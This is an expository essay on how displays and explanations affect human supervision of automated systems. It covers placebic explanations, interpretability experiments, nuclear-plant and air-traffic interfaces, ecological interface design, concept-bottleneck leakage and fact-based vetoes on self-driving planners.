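People may accept an explanation even when it tells them nothing. In a psychology experiment, researchers asked people at a library copier, 120 in all, to let them go first. When the job was small, 60 per cent agreed without being given a reason, 94 per cent agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93 per cent agreed when the reason was only "because I have to make copies".

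*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the same idea with a diet app. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, and another saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The third group saw explanations that mentioned calories and nutritional values and gave the app's degree of certainty.

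| Number of people out of ten who | No explanation | Empty explanation | Detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The groups were tiny, every participant had a background in IT, and little was at stake. But the detailed explanations were unfaithful too, because Eiband and colleagues had not built an algorithm and the app made none of the calculations it described. People's trust therefore could not have depended on a connection between the explanation and the system.

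Later experiments with misleading explanations gave mixed results. In *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), 162 people used an unreliable system whose answers they could hardly judge. Those who saw potentially misleading explanations reported significantly more trust than those who saw only its predictions. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, people judged whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest, but fewer of them followed the AI when it gave a bogus explanation, and they tended to go with their own intuition. The results may differ because almost anyone can form an opinion of a pop song. False explanations may persuade people most when they have no view of their own and most need a true explanation.

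In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) took explanations that AI models had written about moral situations shown in pictures, then left out steps, inserted contradictions or added invented details. Among 800 participants, trust often depended on whether people agreed with the conclusion, regardless of flaws in the reasoning. A confident tone made people examine the text less but hardly changed their stated trust and agreement, so a survey about trust would not have detected the effect.

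Operators' judgement is a poor way to detect an unfaithful display when they agree with the system's action. For example, a passenger who agrees that a car should brake has little reason to question the explanation it displays.

### A true account can hide a mistake

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested a display that showed people exactly how a system works. Over four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Some saw the formula itself, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its estimate. The formula used either two facts about an apartment or eight, but everyone saw the same apartments and estimates.

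In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula were best at predicting its estimates. On ordinary apartments, though, they followed those estimates no more closely than people who saw only the estimates of the eight-fact version. They said they were slightly more confident in the formula, but this did not show in their prices.

The researchers then invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula overpriced it because it added over a million dollars for the bathrooms regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, although the cause was on their screen. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

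Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran two more experiments to find the reason. When people wrote down their own price before seeing the formula, the difference disappeared. It came back in the last experiment, in which people saw the formula's estimate first, but not for those who also saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment. In the first two experiments, people had also typed in a guess at the formula's estimate before giving their own price, which may have pulled their price towards that guess. But the difference also appeared in the last experiment, which left out that step, so the guess can't be the whole explanation.

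This is the clearest evidence that a faithful display is not enough to ensure good judgement. However, the participants were ordinary people paid a couple of dollars to guess house prices, and trained operators might cope better with the extra information.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) report three experiments in which crews of licensed operators controlled a full simulation of a nuclear plant. The first two experiments studied controllers, interlocks (which block unsafe actions) and other automation attached to single parts of the plant. New displays showed what this automation was doing, partly through symbols beside the components.

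*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reports that crews using these displays responded faster to problems, noticed more deviations in the plant, achieved more of their goals and found the work less complex. Their awareness of the situation improved only in the second experiment, where they heard spoken messages about why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

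In the third experiment, an automatic system started up the cold plant by itself while the crew monitored it and stepped in when it was interrupted. Two extra displays showed which step the system was on, any alerts, and what it had done so far. The displays did not clearly improve awareness, workload or goals achieved. Crews with the extra displays noticed fewer deviations in the plant and made fewer checks.

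Crews without those displays had to work out what the automatic system was doing from the plant's own readings, which probably kept their attention on the plant. Crews with the displays probably made a mistake like that of the Royal Majesty's officers, who followed the map on their console instead of the buoys outside. The position of the displays could also explain the result, since the earlier ones put much of the information beside the equipment and the later ones put it on separate screens. The experiments varied both at once, so they don't show which mattered.

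Most research on transparency is more favourable. van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments and found an overall benefit, though 12 of them used students or other non-experts. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites a later meta-analysis, a statistical combination of many experiments, which found a large improvement in accuracy, a medium one in speed, and more dependence on the automation. If the advice was usually right, transparency could have produced these results just by persuading people to follow it. But *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that people also got better at telling good advice from bad, and that speed and workload improved. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that transparency usually helps, although some studies found no gain and others found a bias towards agreeing with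 the advice.

The tasks in these experiments differed from Bansal's, which may explain why the findings seem to conflict. In many of the transparency experiments, people could check details of a proposal, such as how long a drone would take to reach a search area or how much fuel it would use, against known requirements. Highlighted words in a beer review give the reader nothing comparable to check. A display may therefore help most when it includes facts the operator can use to tell that the machine is wrong.

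### Screens in cars

Research on car displays has focused on what passengers like. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes an on-road study in which a coloured map of detected objects on the windscreen increased people's trust in the vehicle. An experimenter played the part of the automation, so the study could test how people reacted to the display but not whether it accurately reflected a real driving system. Other studies cited in the paper found that people prefer explanations just before the car acts, and mainly in risky situations. A constant stream of explanations can overload drivers who still have to supervise.

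Atakishiyev and colleagues also had a vision-language model answer questions about five recorded traffic scenes. It seemed to answer ordinary questions correctly but failed on trick questions, such as why a car was turning left when it was actually turning right. A nervous passenger could ask such a question in good faith and get a fluent explanation of something the car isn't doing.

The review by van de Merwe and colleagues included only two driving experiments, and neither required anyone to take control, so they can't show whether a display helps a driver to step in. Studies of drones provide better evidence on planned paths. In those studies, showing a drone's projected path improved operators' awareness. This probably carries over to cars, because a path on the screen, unlike a picture of a pedestrian, directly predicts what the car will do, and the driver can see within seconds whether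 the prediction was right.

Looking at any of these screens also takes the driver's eyes off the road. DaSilva made this complaint about Tesla's Reality View in November 2026. In its manual for the *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning*, Tesla tells drivers to "always watch the road in front of you". A car at 110 km/h travels 61 metres during a two-second glance at the screen.

The complaint points to a real difficulty, because a driver can use a faithful display to catch the car's mistakes only by comparing it with the road, and each comparison means looking away from the road. A lifelike street scene may attract longer glances than a simple drawing, though in November it was too early for good evidence on this. Researchers could track the eyes of drivers using Reality View, Tesla's older display or a blank screen, and measure how quickly each group reacts when the car makes a mistake. If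 drivers with the blank screen reacted fastest, the displays would be doing harm even if they were faithful.

### The case for showing less

All of this supports an argument for simple displays. Operators supervise a machine by predicting what it will do, which they can usually do without knowing how it works. Nobody could read the thousands of internal numbers that determine whether a car brakes, and trying to would take a driver's attention off the road. Designers should therefore show only the machine's next action and perhaps one reason for it.

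There is good evidence that showing people more of how a system works doesn't always help them. In the first two apartment experiments, people who saw the longer, eight-weight formula were worst at predicting its estimates and at pricing ordinary apartments. Bond and Glenister gave people low, medium or high transparency in a fishing task, and more transparency overwhelmed them without improving their performance or awareness. Skraaning and colleagues point out that electronic stability control, which brakes a car's wheels to stop it skidding, works silently and saves thousands of lives a year. Seeing its calculations would make hardly any driver safer.

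If designers have a full list of a machine's states, they can use Heymann and Degani's method to prove which details a display may leave out. Designers of learned systems have to judge this from experience, which comes mostly from routine operation.

Overall accuracy is a very poor guide to which of two displays is safer. Suppose a car approaches 10,000 obstacles and fails to brake for ten of them. A screen that always shows "will brake" is right 99.9 per cent of the time but never warns the driver of a failure. A second screen warns of eight of the failures but also gives 190 false warnings. It is right only 98.1 per cent of the time, yet it is the only one that could prevent a crash. However, only about one in 25 of its warnings is correct, so a driver may learn to ignore them.

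Designers can leave out too much, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. The aircraft's larger engines made it handle differently from earlier 737s, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing expected MCAS to work reliably in the background. The cockpit did not show when it was active, and the crew manual did not mention it. On almost every flight, pilots could predict how the aircraft would behave without knowing that MCAS existed. Then faulty sensor readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in 2019. Both crews struggled to counter it, and both aircraft crashed.

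Skraaning and colleagues allow for some silent automation, suggesting that MCAS might have been safe to hide if it had compared several sensors, among other changes. That seems right, but a designer has to establish that a system is reliable before hiding it, and a learned system's rare failures are the hardest part to measure. Also, the more dependable a machine is, the less likely its supervisor is to notice when it needs help, a problem van de Merwe and colleagues call the automation conundrum.

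As a compromise, a display could stay simple until something unusual happens, like the red message in the apartment experiment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose training a second model to detect unusual cases. But the researchers knew when to show the message because they had invented the odd apartments themselves. A car would have to recognize unusual situations on its own, and if its warning system used the same features as its driving model, a pedestrian not represented in those features would not trigger a warning.

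Designers could also simplify the display of the task instead of the display of the machine. In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues gave such displays to licensed nuclear operators in a full plant simulator. Their results suggest that operators with these displays were markedly better at monitoring for events nobody had anticipated, where a summary of the automation's usual behaviour is least likely to help.

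## Ecological interface design: showing the limits of the task

The displays that helped nuclear operators notice unanticipated events in Lau and colleagues' study came from a method called ecological interface design (EID). An ecological display shows the task, including the physical laws and equipment limits that apply whether a person or a machine is in control, while most of the displays discussed so far describe the machine. If designers also draw the machine's chosen action on the ecological display, an operator can judge that action without knowing how the machine chose it.

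Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen, two engineers who studied how people run complex plants, developed ecological interface design around 1990. Control rooms at the time usually had one indicator for each sensor. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, illustrate the drawback with a person who has to tie a shoe by typing commands to two robot arms. The person can't see the shoe, only 15 dials that show the positions of the shoe, both laces and both arms in three dimensions. Even though the dials are accurate, tying the shoe would be extremely hard, and noticing a snapped lace would be even harder.

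### Five levels, from purpose to parts

An EID designer begins by studying the plant or vehicle rather than the habits of its users. The main tool is the abstraction hierarchy, which describes the system at five levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts. At any level, the designer can look one level up to see why something is there and one level down to see how it works.

Vicente and Rasmussen's standard example is DURESS, a simulated water-heating system with two tanks. One tank must supply water at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C, and each must hold enough to meet a changing demand. The operator controls six valves, two pumps and two heaters.

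| Level | What it describes in DURESS |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Supplying enough water at the two temperatures |
| Abstract function | The balance of mass and the balance of energy in each tank |
| Generalised function | Adding, storing and removing water and heat |
| Physical function | The settings of the valves, pumps and heaters |
| Physical form | The layout and appearance of the parts |

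An ordinary diagram of the system shows the targets, the settings and the pipes, but leaves out the levels of abstract function and generalised function, which explain most of the system's awkward behaviour. For example, opening a valve to raise the water level also cools the tank, because the incoming water is cold. It can also reduce the flow to the other tank, because either supply line can feed both.

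How to draw all this depends on how people think while they work. Rasmussen distinguished three kinds of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is practised action that needs little conscious thought, such as riding a bicycle. Rule-based behaviour is recognising a familiar situation and applying a known rule. Knowledge-based behaviour is reasoning from an understanding of how the system works, which is slow and prone to error but necessary when no rule covers the situation. In *Ecological interface design*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) aimed for displays that never force people into a more demanding kind of thinking than the task requires and that support all three kinds of behaviour.

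On the DURESS display, an operator can drag a valve's marker and watch the flow change, and soon becomes skilled at doing so. A useful rule is to stabilise the water level before setting the temperature, because changing the amount of water later would alter the temperature again. In an earlier experiment with a similar system, most people needed 12 trials to discover this rule. Vicente and Rasmussen expected people to learn it faster from a display that showed how the amount of water affects the temperature.

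### How a leak breaks the balance

Two equations govern each tank:

d*V*/d*t* = (*W*<sub>in</sub> − *W*<sub>out</sub>) / *ρ*

*T* = *E* / (*V* *ρ* *c*)

*V* is the volume of water, *W*<sub>in</sub> and *W*<sub>out</sub> are the masses flowing in and out each second, and *ρ* is the density of water. *T* is the temperature, *E* is the stored heat energy, and *c* is the energy needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree.

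The display turns the first equation into a funnel shape. The width of the top represents the inflow, the width of the bottom the outflow, and the height the volume of water in the tank. A line joins the ends of the two widths. When inflow equals outflow, the line is vertical and the level should stay constant. If the bottom is wider than the top, the line slopes and the level should fall. A second funnel shows the energy, with separate bars for the heat from the heater and the heat carried in by the water. Between the two funnels, a diagonal line connects the volume and the energy to the temperature, as in the second equation.

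Suppose a tank holds 600 kilograms of water at 40 °C, with 6 kilograms flowing in and 6 flowing out each second. A crack then leaks another kilogram a second, which bypasses the outflow meter.

| Reading | Before the leak | One minute later |
|---|---|---|
| Inflow | 6 kg/s | 6 kg/s |
| Outflow at the meter | 6 kg/s | 6 kg/s |
| Water in the tank | 600 kg | 540 kg |
| Stored energy, compared with the start | 100% | 90% |
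| Temperature | 40 °C | 40 °C |

The line in the mass funnel is still vertical, so the water level should be steady, but the level is falling. Water must be leaving by a route that the meter doesn't measure. The energy funnel shows the same contradiction. If only heat were escaping, the energy would fall while the water level held steady, so comparing the two funnels helps identify the fault.

The temperature does not reveal the leak, because the leak removes water and heat in the same proportion. An operator watching an ordinary diagram could find the leak from the flow meters and the level, but would have to think of comparing them. The ecological display shows this comparison. Nobody had to anticipate a crack in that place, because any loss of water breaks the same balance.

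### Comparisons with ordinary displays

*Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports a six-month comparison on DURESS II, a later version of the simulation. Two groups started the system up, adjusted it, shut it down and dealt with routine and unusual faults. One used an ecological display and the other a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments. Overall, the group with the ecological display detected faults faster, diagnosed them more accurately and compensated for them faster. Six months is long enough to become skilled with either display, so the advantage probably didn't come only from beginners struggling with the conventional one. But individuals differed substantially, so the better average doesn't mean that every operator benefited.

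Noticing a fault and understanding it may also require different displays. Catherine Burns found in 2000 that people detected failed sensors soonest on a display that kept related data fairly separate, but diagnosed the failures fastest and most accurately on the display that integrated the data most.

Reising (1999), in *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators*, compared an ecological display with a conventional one on a simulated pasteurisation plant and found that the ecological display was not better overall for diagnosis or control. Reising suggested that a formal analysis of operators' activities might improve the ecological design. The study also examined sensors, which raise the most serious difficulty for the method.

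### When there are too few sensors

The mass funnel can reveal a leak only if the inflow, outflow and level are measured separately. Suppose the tank has no outflow meter, and the display's software calculates the outflow from the inflow and the change in level. If 6 kilograms of water enter each second and the amount in the tank falls by 1 kilogram each second, the software calculates an outflow of 7 kilograms per second. The bottom of the funnel widens, the line slopes, and the level falls as the slope predicts, so the balance looks intact and the operator concludes that customers are using more water. Because the software has already used the conservation of mass to calculate the outflow, the operator can't use that law to find a leak.

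A faulty sensor causes the opposite problem. If an outflow meter is stuck at 6 when 7 kilograms are leaving through the proper pipe, the display looks exactly as it did for the crack.

Reising found that information about the plant's higher-level functions seemed to help diagnosis when it came from dedicated sensors. When the software derived it from sensors elsewhere in the plant, people using the ecological display still detected and reasoned about faults better than those using the conventional display, but their diagnoses were less accurate. Sensor failures did not impair steady control of the plant with either display.

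A comparison published in 2004 varied both the display and the number of sensors. People made the best diagnoses when they used the ecological display with a full set of sensors. With a minimal set, the display's advantage disappeared, and people using it did slightly worse than those using the conventional diagram, although the difference was not statistically significant. A plant that adds the ecological display without the extra sensors could therefore not get its benefit.

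Critics have also worried that operators will trust an orderly display even when its data are bad. *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, a 2015 paper by Clark Borst, John Flach and Joost Ellerbroek, reviewed the evidence, including several experiments in which ecological displays helped people diagnose sensor failures. These results count against the claim that such displays are always fragile, but the 2004 comparison shows that this benefit depends on having enough sensors. According to *Designing for Situation Awareness*, by Mulder, Borst and van Paassen, the 2015 paper also rejected the idea that an ecological display should be simple enough to turn novices into experts quickly. Displays for complex work have to be complex, and their users need training to read them.

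Training doesn't help when the designer has left something out of the display. In the shoe-tying example, lace tension would help reveal a snapped lace, but none of the 15 dials shows it. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge that operators "have to trust the designer" to have chosen the right properties. They argue that laws such as the conservation of energy still hold after an unexpected fault, so operators can reason from them. This approach works well for water tanks, but many tasks have no equally dependable law.

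### Checking advice in air traffic control

Engineers at Delft University of Technology have spent years extending the method from industrial plants to vehicles. Ordinary conflict-avoidance software calculates how close two aircraft will come and recommends a manoeuvre, but does not show its calculations. Mulder and colleagues report that this leaves users wondering why the software proposed a solution and what would happen if they ignored it. The Delft engineers instead look for a way to show the possible actions that is valid for both the human and the computer.

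For air traffic controllers, this picture is the solution space diagram, a ring around an aircraft on the radar screen. The direction of a point from the centre gives a heading, and its distance from the centre gives a speed. Shaded triangles cover the combinations of speed and heading that would bring the aircraft within five nautical miles of another one, and an arrow marks the aircraft's current speed and heading. If the tip of the arrow lies in a triangle, the controller has to change the aircraft's speed or heading to move it out.

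Suppose aircraft A is flying north at 240 knots. Aircraft B, at the same height, is 20 nautical miles further north and 20 further east, and is flying west at 240 knots. They will collide in five minutes. The distance *d* between them is 28.3 nautical miles. The closest they will come is

*d* × sin *α*

where *α* is the angle between the direction of B and A's velocity relative to B. To keep the aircraft five miles apart, *α* has to be at least 10.2 degrees.

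| Instruction to aircraft A | *α* | Closest approach | Position of the arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as before | 0° | 0 nautical miles | in the triangle |
| Slow to 180 knots | 8.1° | 4.0 | in the triangle |
| Turn 15° right | 7.5° | 3.7 | in the triangle |
| Turn 25° right | 12.5° | 6.1 | outside |

If the software recommends a 15-degree turn, the controller can see that the new arrow would still end in the triangle and that a slightly larger turn would work. The controller doesn't need to find out whether the software used the wrong wind speed or overlooked B.

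The triangles need more data than radar provides, such as each aircraft's speed limits and destination. Much of this data comes from ADS-B, a system through which aircraft broadcast their own positions and other data. Field studies have found errors of up to 7.5 nautical miles in these positions. If B's reported position lags that far behind its real one, the diagram in the example gives a closest approach of 5.3 miles, so the arrow of an aircraft on course for a collision lies just outside the triangle.

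The controller's one clue is that B's triangle points about nine degrees to one side of B's symbol, because the aircraft symbols come from radar and the triangles from ADS-B. This mismatch is fairly easy to see with two aircraft on the screen, but harder with eleven, because the triangles overlap. Distance also makes it harder to see, and beyond about 50 nautical miles even a 7.5-mile error is invisible.

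### The Delft experiment on faulty advice

In 2017, Delft researchers reported an experiment that tested whether people supervising automation could catch this kind of error. The participants were 16 students and staff who already knew the diagram, though none was a professional controller. The software recommended a heading or speed, and participants had 30 seconds to accept or reject it before it took effect. The researchers had written the recommendations in advance so that everyone got the same ones. In the runs with a fault, one aircraft's reported position lagged 7.5 nautical miles behind its radar position, which made three of the four recommendations wrong.

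Everyone had the diagram, but half also had links between its parts and the aircraft. Clicking on a triangle highlighted the aircraft that had caused it, and pointing at an aircraft highlighted its triangle. In complex traffic, significantly more people with these links than without them identified the faulty aircraft and explained the error. The difference was not significant in simple traffic.

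Better diagnosis did not lead to significantly better decisions. Both groups often accepted wrong advice, and only three of the 16 people rejected nearly all of it. Two of those three had the links and routinely clicked the triangles nearest to the recommended course.

Many of the participants who accepted wrong advice had a reason besides trust. They could steer an aircraft by hand only after the software had made a recommendation for it, whether or not they accepted the recommendation. Ten of the 16 participants used the buttons mainly to get control, then carried out their own plans. In the runs without a fault, participants gave about 55 per cent more commands than necessary, and a few kept adjusting courses that were already safe.

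The evidence for the links is weak. Each group had only eight people, the researchers tested many measures, and the result for diagnosis was barely significant (*p* = 0.046). Everyone used the diagram, so the experiment can't show whether it was better than an ordinary radar screen. But the experiment did reveal an unexpected drawback of showing every safe action. People see alternatives to the machine's recommendation, and they may prefer their own choice even when the recommendation is fine.

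Ecological displays may have a lasting effect on how people think. In *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces*, students who had trained with an ecological display did no better in a final traffic test than students who had trained with instructions. But even after the display was removed, the students who had trained with it reasoned more laboriously, from rules and principles, and considered goals beyond avoiding conflicts.

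### When the machine has other goals

People are sometimes right to disagree with the machine. In *Human-Automation Collaboration in Dynamic Mission Planning*, Linegang, Stoner and colleagues (2006) studied US Navy software that planned routes for unmanned vehicles and found that experts sometimes questioned its plans. A commander who told the software to look for threats in an area might assume that the vehicles should stay hidden, while the software had a built-in goal of saving fuel, so the two would evaluate the same route by different standards.

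Linegang and colleagues proposed a map with a blue boundary around areas where the enemy could detect a vehicle and a red one around areas where the vehicle could be lost. An operator could open up the red boundary to see whether the danger came from weapons, weather or lack of fuel. A commander who saw a long detour around a blue area could decide that secrecy no longer mattered and allow a shorter route. This was only a design concept. Experts familiar with the planning software were generally positive about it, while others objected to combining kinds of information they were used to seeing separately.

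The method can also help with automation that gives no advice. Height and speed both give an aircraft energy, and a pilot can trade one for the other. A pilot who is too high and too slow can lower the nose, but one who is too low and too slow needs more engine power. In *Ecological Automation Design, Extending Work Domain Analysis*, Amelink (2010) added the aircraft's energy to a display that draws the approach path as a tunnel. A preliminary evaluation suggested that this helped pilots fly approaches.

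Amelink opens with the 2009 crash of a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 near Amsterdam, in which a faulty altimeter disrupted the autothrottle. The Dutch Safety Board found that the only cockpit indication of the wrong autothrottle mode was the word "RETARD". An energy display would probably have shown that the aircraft was running short of energy, whether or not the pilots understood that word. But they would still have had to look at the display, and crews busy with other work often fail to do so.

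### A planned path on an independent picture

For a car driven by a neural network, the equivalent would be a picture of where the car can safely go, with the network's planned path drawn on top. The idea is older than EID. In 1938, the psychologist James Gibson, whose work later gave the method the name "ecological", and his colleague Laurence Crooks described driving as staying within a "field of safe travel". *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) reproduces their drawing. In it, the field narrows around other cars, and the driver compares the field with the distance needed to stop.

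The path on this display must be faithful, meaning that the car will follow it. The picture of the road only has to be accurate, and it is better if it doesn't come from the driving network at all. In the earlier example, a separate network misled the driver by drawing 99 of the 100 pedestrians that the driving network had missed. If the same screen also shows the planned path, those 99 pedestrians become warnings, because the driver can see the path running through a person and know that the car will not stop. The driver doesn't need to know whether the network failed to detect the pedestrian or detected one and ignored it.

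This works only if the picture is independent. In the Delft experiment, the faulty position affected both the recommendation and the triangles, so the diagram could make bad advice look safe. The Royal Majesty's position alarm failed for a similar reason, and a car's map of safe space could too if it came from the same encoder as the steering. Separate sensors would be safer, though heavy rain could blind both sets at once.

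Time also limits how useful the display would be to a driver. A controller has minutes to resolve a conflict, but a car travelling at 50 km/h reaches a pedestrian 30 metres ahead in 2.2 seconds. A driver who takes one second to react has 16 metres left, and hard braking takes about 14, so reacting after 1.2 seconds is too late. The display would therefore be more useful for slower decisions, such as whether to overtake, or for a system that checks the path automatically and can block it. Van Paassen and colleagues note that designers have generally built such displays for a single time span. No one has yet built a display that serves both an emergency stop and the next few minutes of a journey.

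The edges of the safe area are also less certain on a road than in the air. Controllers have a rule of five nautical miles, but no rule gives the safe distance from a child who might chase a ball. The display would have to rely on a prediction of what the child will do, probably from another learned model, which can also be wrong. For a coding agent, a display could mark the files that the user has allowed the agent to change, so any planned edit outside them would stand out. The limits of good legal advice would be much harder to draw.

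Even a display that is accurate and shows the machine's actual planned path doesn't show why the machine chose that path. If a car stops at a crossing only because it was already braking, the displayed path ends safely short of the pedestrian and the driver has no reason to object. At the next crossing the path may run straight through, and the display will show the mistake only after the car has planned that path. In the Molly case, a recording of the display could show that the car had planned to drive through where she was standing, but not whether it had registered her.

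## Designs that make the action depend on what is shown

An ecological display lets a driver judge a car's planned path without knowing the reason for it. Engineers can also try to build the car so that the items on its screen affect the path. They can compute the path from those items alone, use the items to rule out paths, or train a model on the recorded reasons for the choices of a planner that follows written rules.

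### Computing the action from a short list

A concept bottleneck is a network with two stages. The first stage turns an image into a list of named items, and the second computes the answer from that list, without access to the image. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes one that grades arthritis from knee X-rays using ten items, such as bone spurs, and another that identifies 200 bird species using 112 items, such as wing colour. If a radiologist sees that the network has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur, she can correct that item and the network will recalculate the grade.

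The X-ray bottleneck was slightly more accurate than an ordinary network. On birds, the list had a cost:

| Design | Species misidentified | Can editing an item change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | It has no items |
| Items and species predicted side by side | 16.2% | No |
| Bottleneck, both stages trained together | 19.9% | Yes |
| Bottleneck, stages trained separately | 24.0% | Yes |

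The side-by-side network made the fewest mistakes. Its layout resembles the one Musk described for Tesla's Reality View, in which the picture and the steering share features but neither affects the other.

A bottleneck can also help people catch mistakes. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, asked 363 people to spot fraudulent emails. When the network was wrong, people who saw only its answer were right 55 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for those who also saw its items. That difference was barely significant, and the items had no significant effect over all the emails. Across this study and a second one on sparrows, with 705 people in total, bottlenecks helped only when the task seemed hard, the items were easy to recognise and people actively tried changing them.

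### How extra information leaks through

The items in a bottleneck are usually numbers between 0 and 1, so each can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose a car's list has one item, "pedestrian", and the screen draws a person whenever its value is above 0.5. If the second stage has learned to brake only above 0.8, then at a value of 0.6 the screen shows a person but the car doesn't brake.

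| Scene | Value of "pedestrian" | Screen | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty crossing | 0.1 | nobody | drives on |
| Person waiting on the pavement | 0.7 | person | drives on |
| Person stepping out | 0.9 | person | brakes |

The screen is always right and the action depends only on the permitted number, but that number also encodes whether the person is moving, which the screen doesn't show. Researchers call this leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that training requires each number to predict its item but doesn't stop it from encoding other information, which in the worst case could be the whole image.

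Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage by comparing how much the network's number and the true item each reveal about the right answer:

leakage = [*I*(*ĉ*, *y*) − *I*(*c*, *y*)] / *H*(*y*)

*H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the answer *y* before anyone looks at the item. *I* is how much of that uncertainty goes away when we know the network's number *ĉ* or the true item *c*. A negative result counts as zero. If the three scenes above are equally common and the car's actions are correct, knowing whether a pedestrian is present removes 27 per cent of the uncertainty about braking. Knowing the network's number removes all of it, so the leakage is 1 − 0.27 = 0.73.

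Ordinary accuracy scores can fail to reveal that a network's answers depend on information outside the displayed items. Parisini and colleagues trained two bottlenecks on pictures of simple shapes, and both got every item and every answer right. When they replaced the networks' numbers with the true values of the items, one network stayed perfect and the other's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. The second network had depended on information that the true values did not contain. An operator who corrected one of its items could easily have made its answer worse.

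A low leakage score can mislead too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average scores of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck, 0.098 and 0.108 for two designs with richer items, and 0.002 for a fourth design. The fourth scored almost zero because it computes its answer from the image instead of from the items, so no information had to leak through the list. These scores come from a single training run, but repeating the run would not fix the problem with the fourth design.

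Engineers can stop leakage by rounding each number to 0 or 1 before the second stage receives it. Parisini and colleagues found almost no leakage in bottlenecks built this way. Almudévar and colleagues propose a less strict method that penalises any part of a number that its item cannot predict. With rounding, the car in the pedestrian example could not distinguish the person waiting from the person stepping out. It would have to brake for both or neither until someone added "stepping out" to the list.

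Even a rounded item may not mean what its label says. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) describes how networks trained on a real driving dataset can confuse pedestrians with red lights, since the car should stop for both. The car then stops correctly while its screen shows a red light that isn't there. The display is faithful, because that item did stop the car, but inaccurate. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) explains that if engineers later allow the car to pass red lights in an emergency, it may drive at a pedestrian it has registered as a red light. Training that checks each item as well as the action makes such confusion less likely.

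### Letting stated facts veto a path

An external check leaves the driving network alone and rejects some of its plans. Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, tested one on Drive-JEPA, an end-to-end planner that proposes 32 paths, each covering the next four seconds, and scores them. A separate language model receives the camera images and writes a fact sheet about the road. A fixed rule then removes every path that breaks any of five clauses:

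- No corner of the car may go more than 0.5 metres beyond the stated free width of the road.
- The car must stay at least 0.5 metres from every stated road user, assuming that each keeps its stated speed and direction.
- The car may not drive any distance in a lane that the sheet lists as oncoming.
- The car may not cross the stop line at a stated red light.
- The front bumper may not go more than 3 metres beyond the stated free distance, which ends at the first place where the car has to stop.

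The car takes the path with the highest planner score among those that pass the check. Suppose the sheet gives a free distance of 20 metres, the highest-scoring path covers 30 metres and the second-highest covers 22. The check rejects the highest-scoring path, and the screen can truthfully show the 20-metre limit as the reason.

But if all 32 paths break a clause, the car follows the planner's original choice. So a driver who sees a red light on the fact sheet can't be sure that the car will stop. A screen using this design would need to warn the driver whenever the check finds no acceptable path.

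Jain and colleagues ran the check on a benchmark of difficult scenes, many of them simulated. Its score combines safety, progress and comfort, with a maximum of 100. They used two controls to test whether the facts themselves made a difference. In one, they gave the check a fact sheet from another scene. In the other, called the matched control, they changed the path in the same frames where the real check had changed it, but took the planner's next-best path without consulting any facts. The matched control matters because the planner's first choice in those frames may be so poor that almost any change would help.

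| Facts used | Score | Gain over no check (95% interval) | Gain over matched control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | – | – |
| Written by the language model | 43.6 | 2.4 (0.1 to 4.7) | 2.0 (−0.1 to 4.2) |
| Exact, from maps and labels | 45.6 | 4.4 (2.4 to 6.4) | 3.6 (1.7 to 5.6) |

The true difference behind the 2.0-point margin could be zero, so the language model's facts may have contributed only by determining when the path changed. The system scored 3.5 points higher with these facts than with shuffled ones, but it scored lower with shuffled facts than with no check at all, so this comparison mainly shows that wrong facts do harm. The result with exact facts is better evidence that true facts can help, though a car on the road would not have exact facts.

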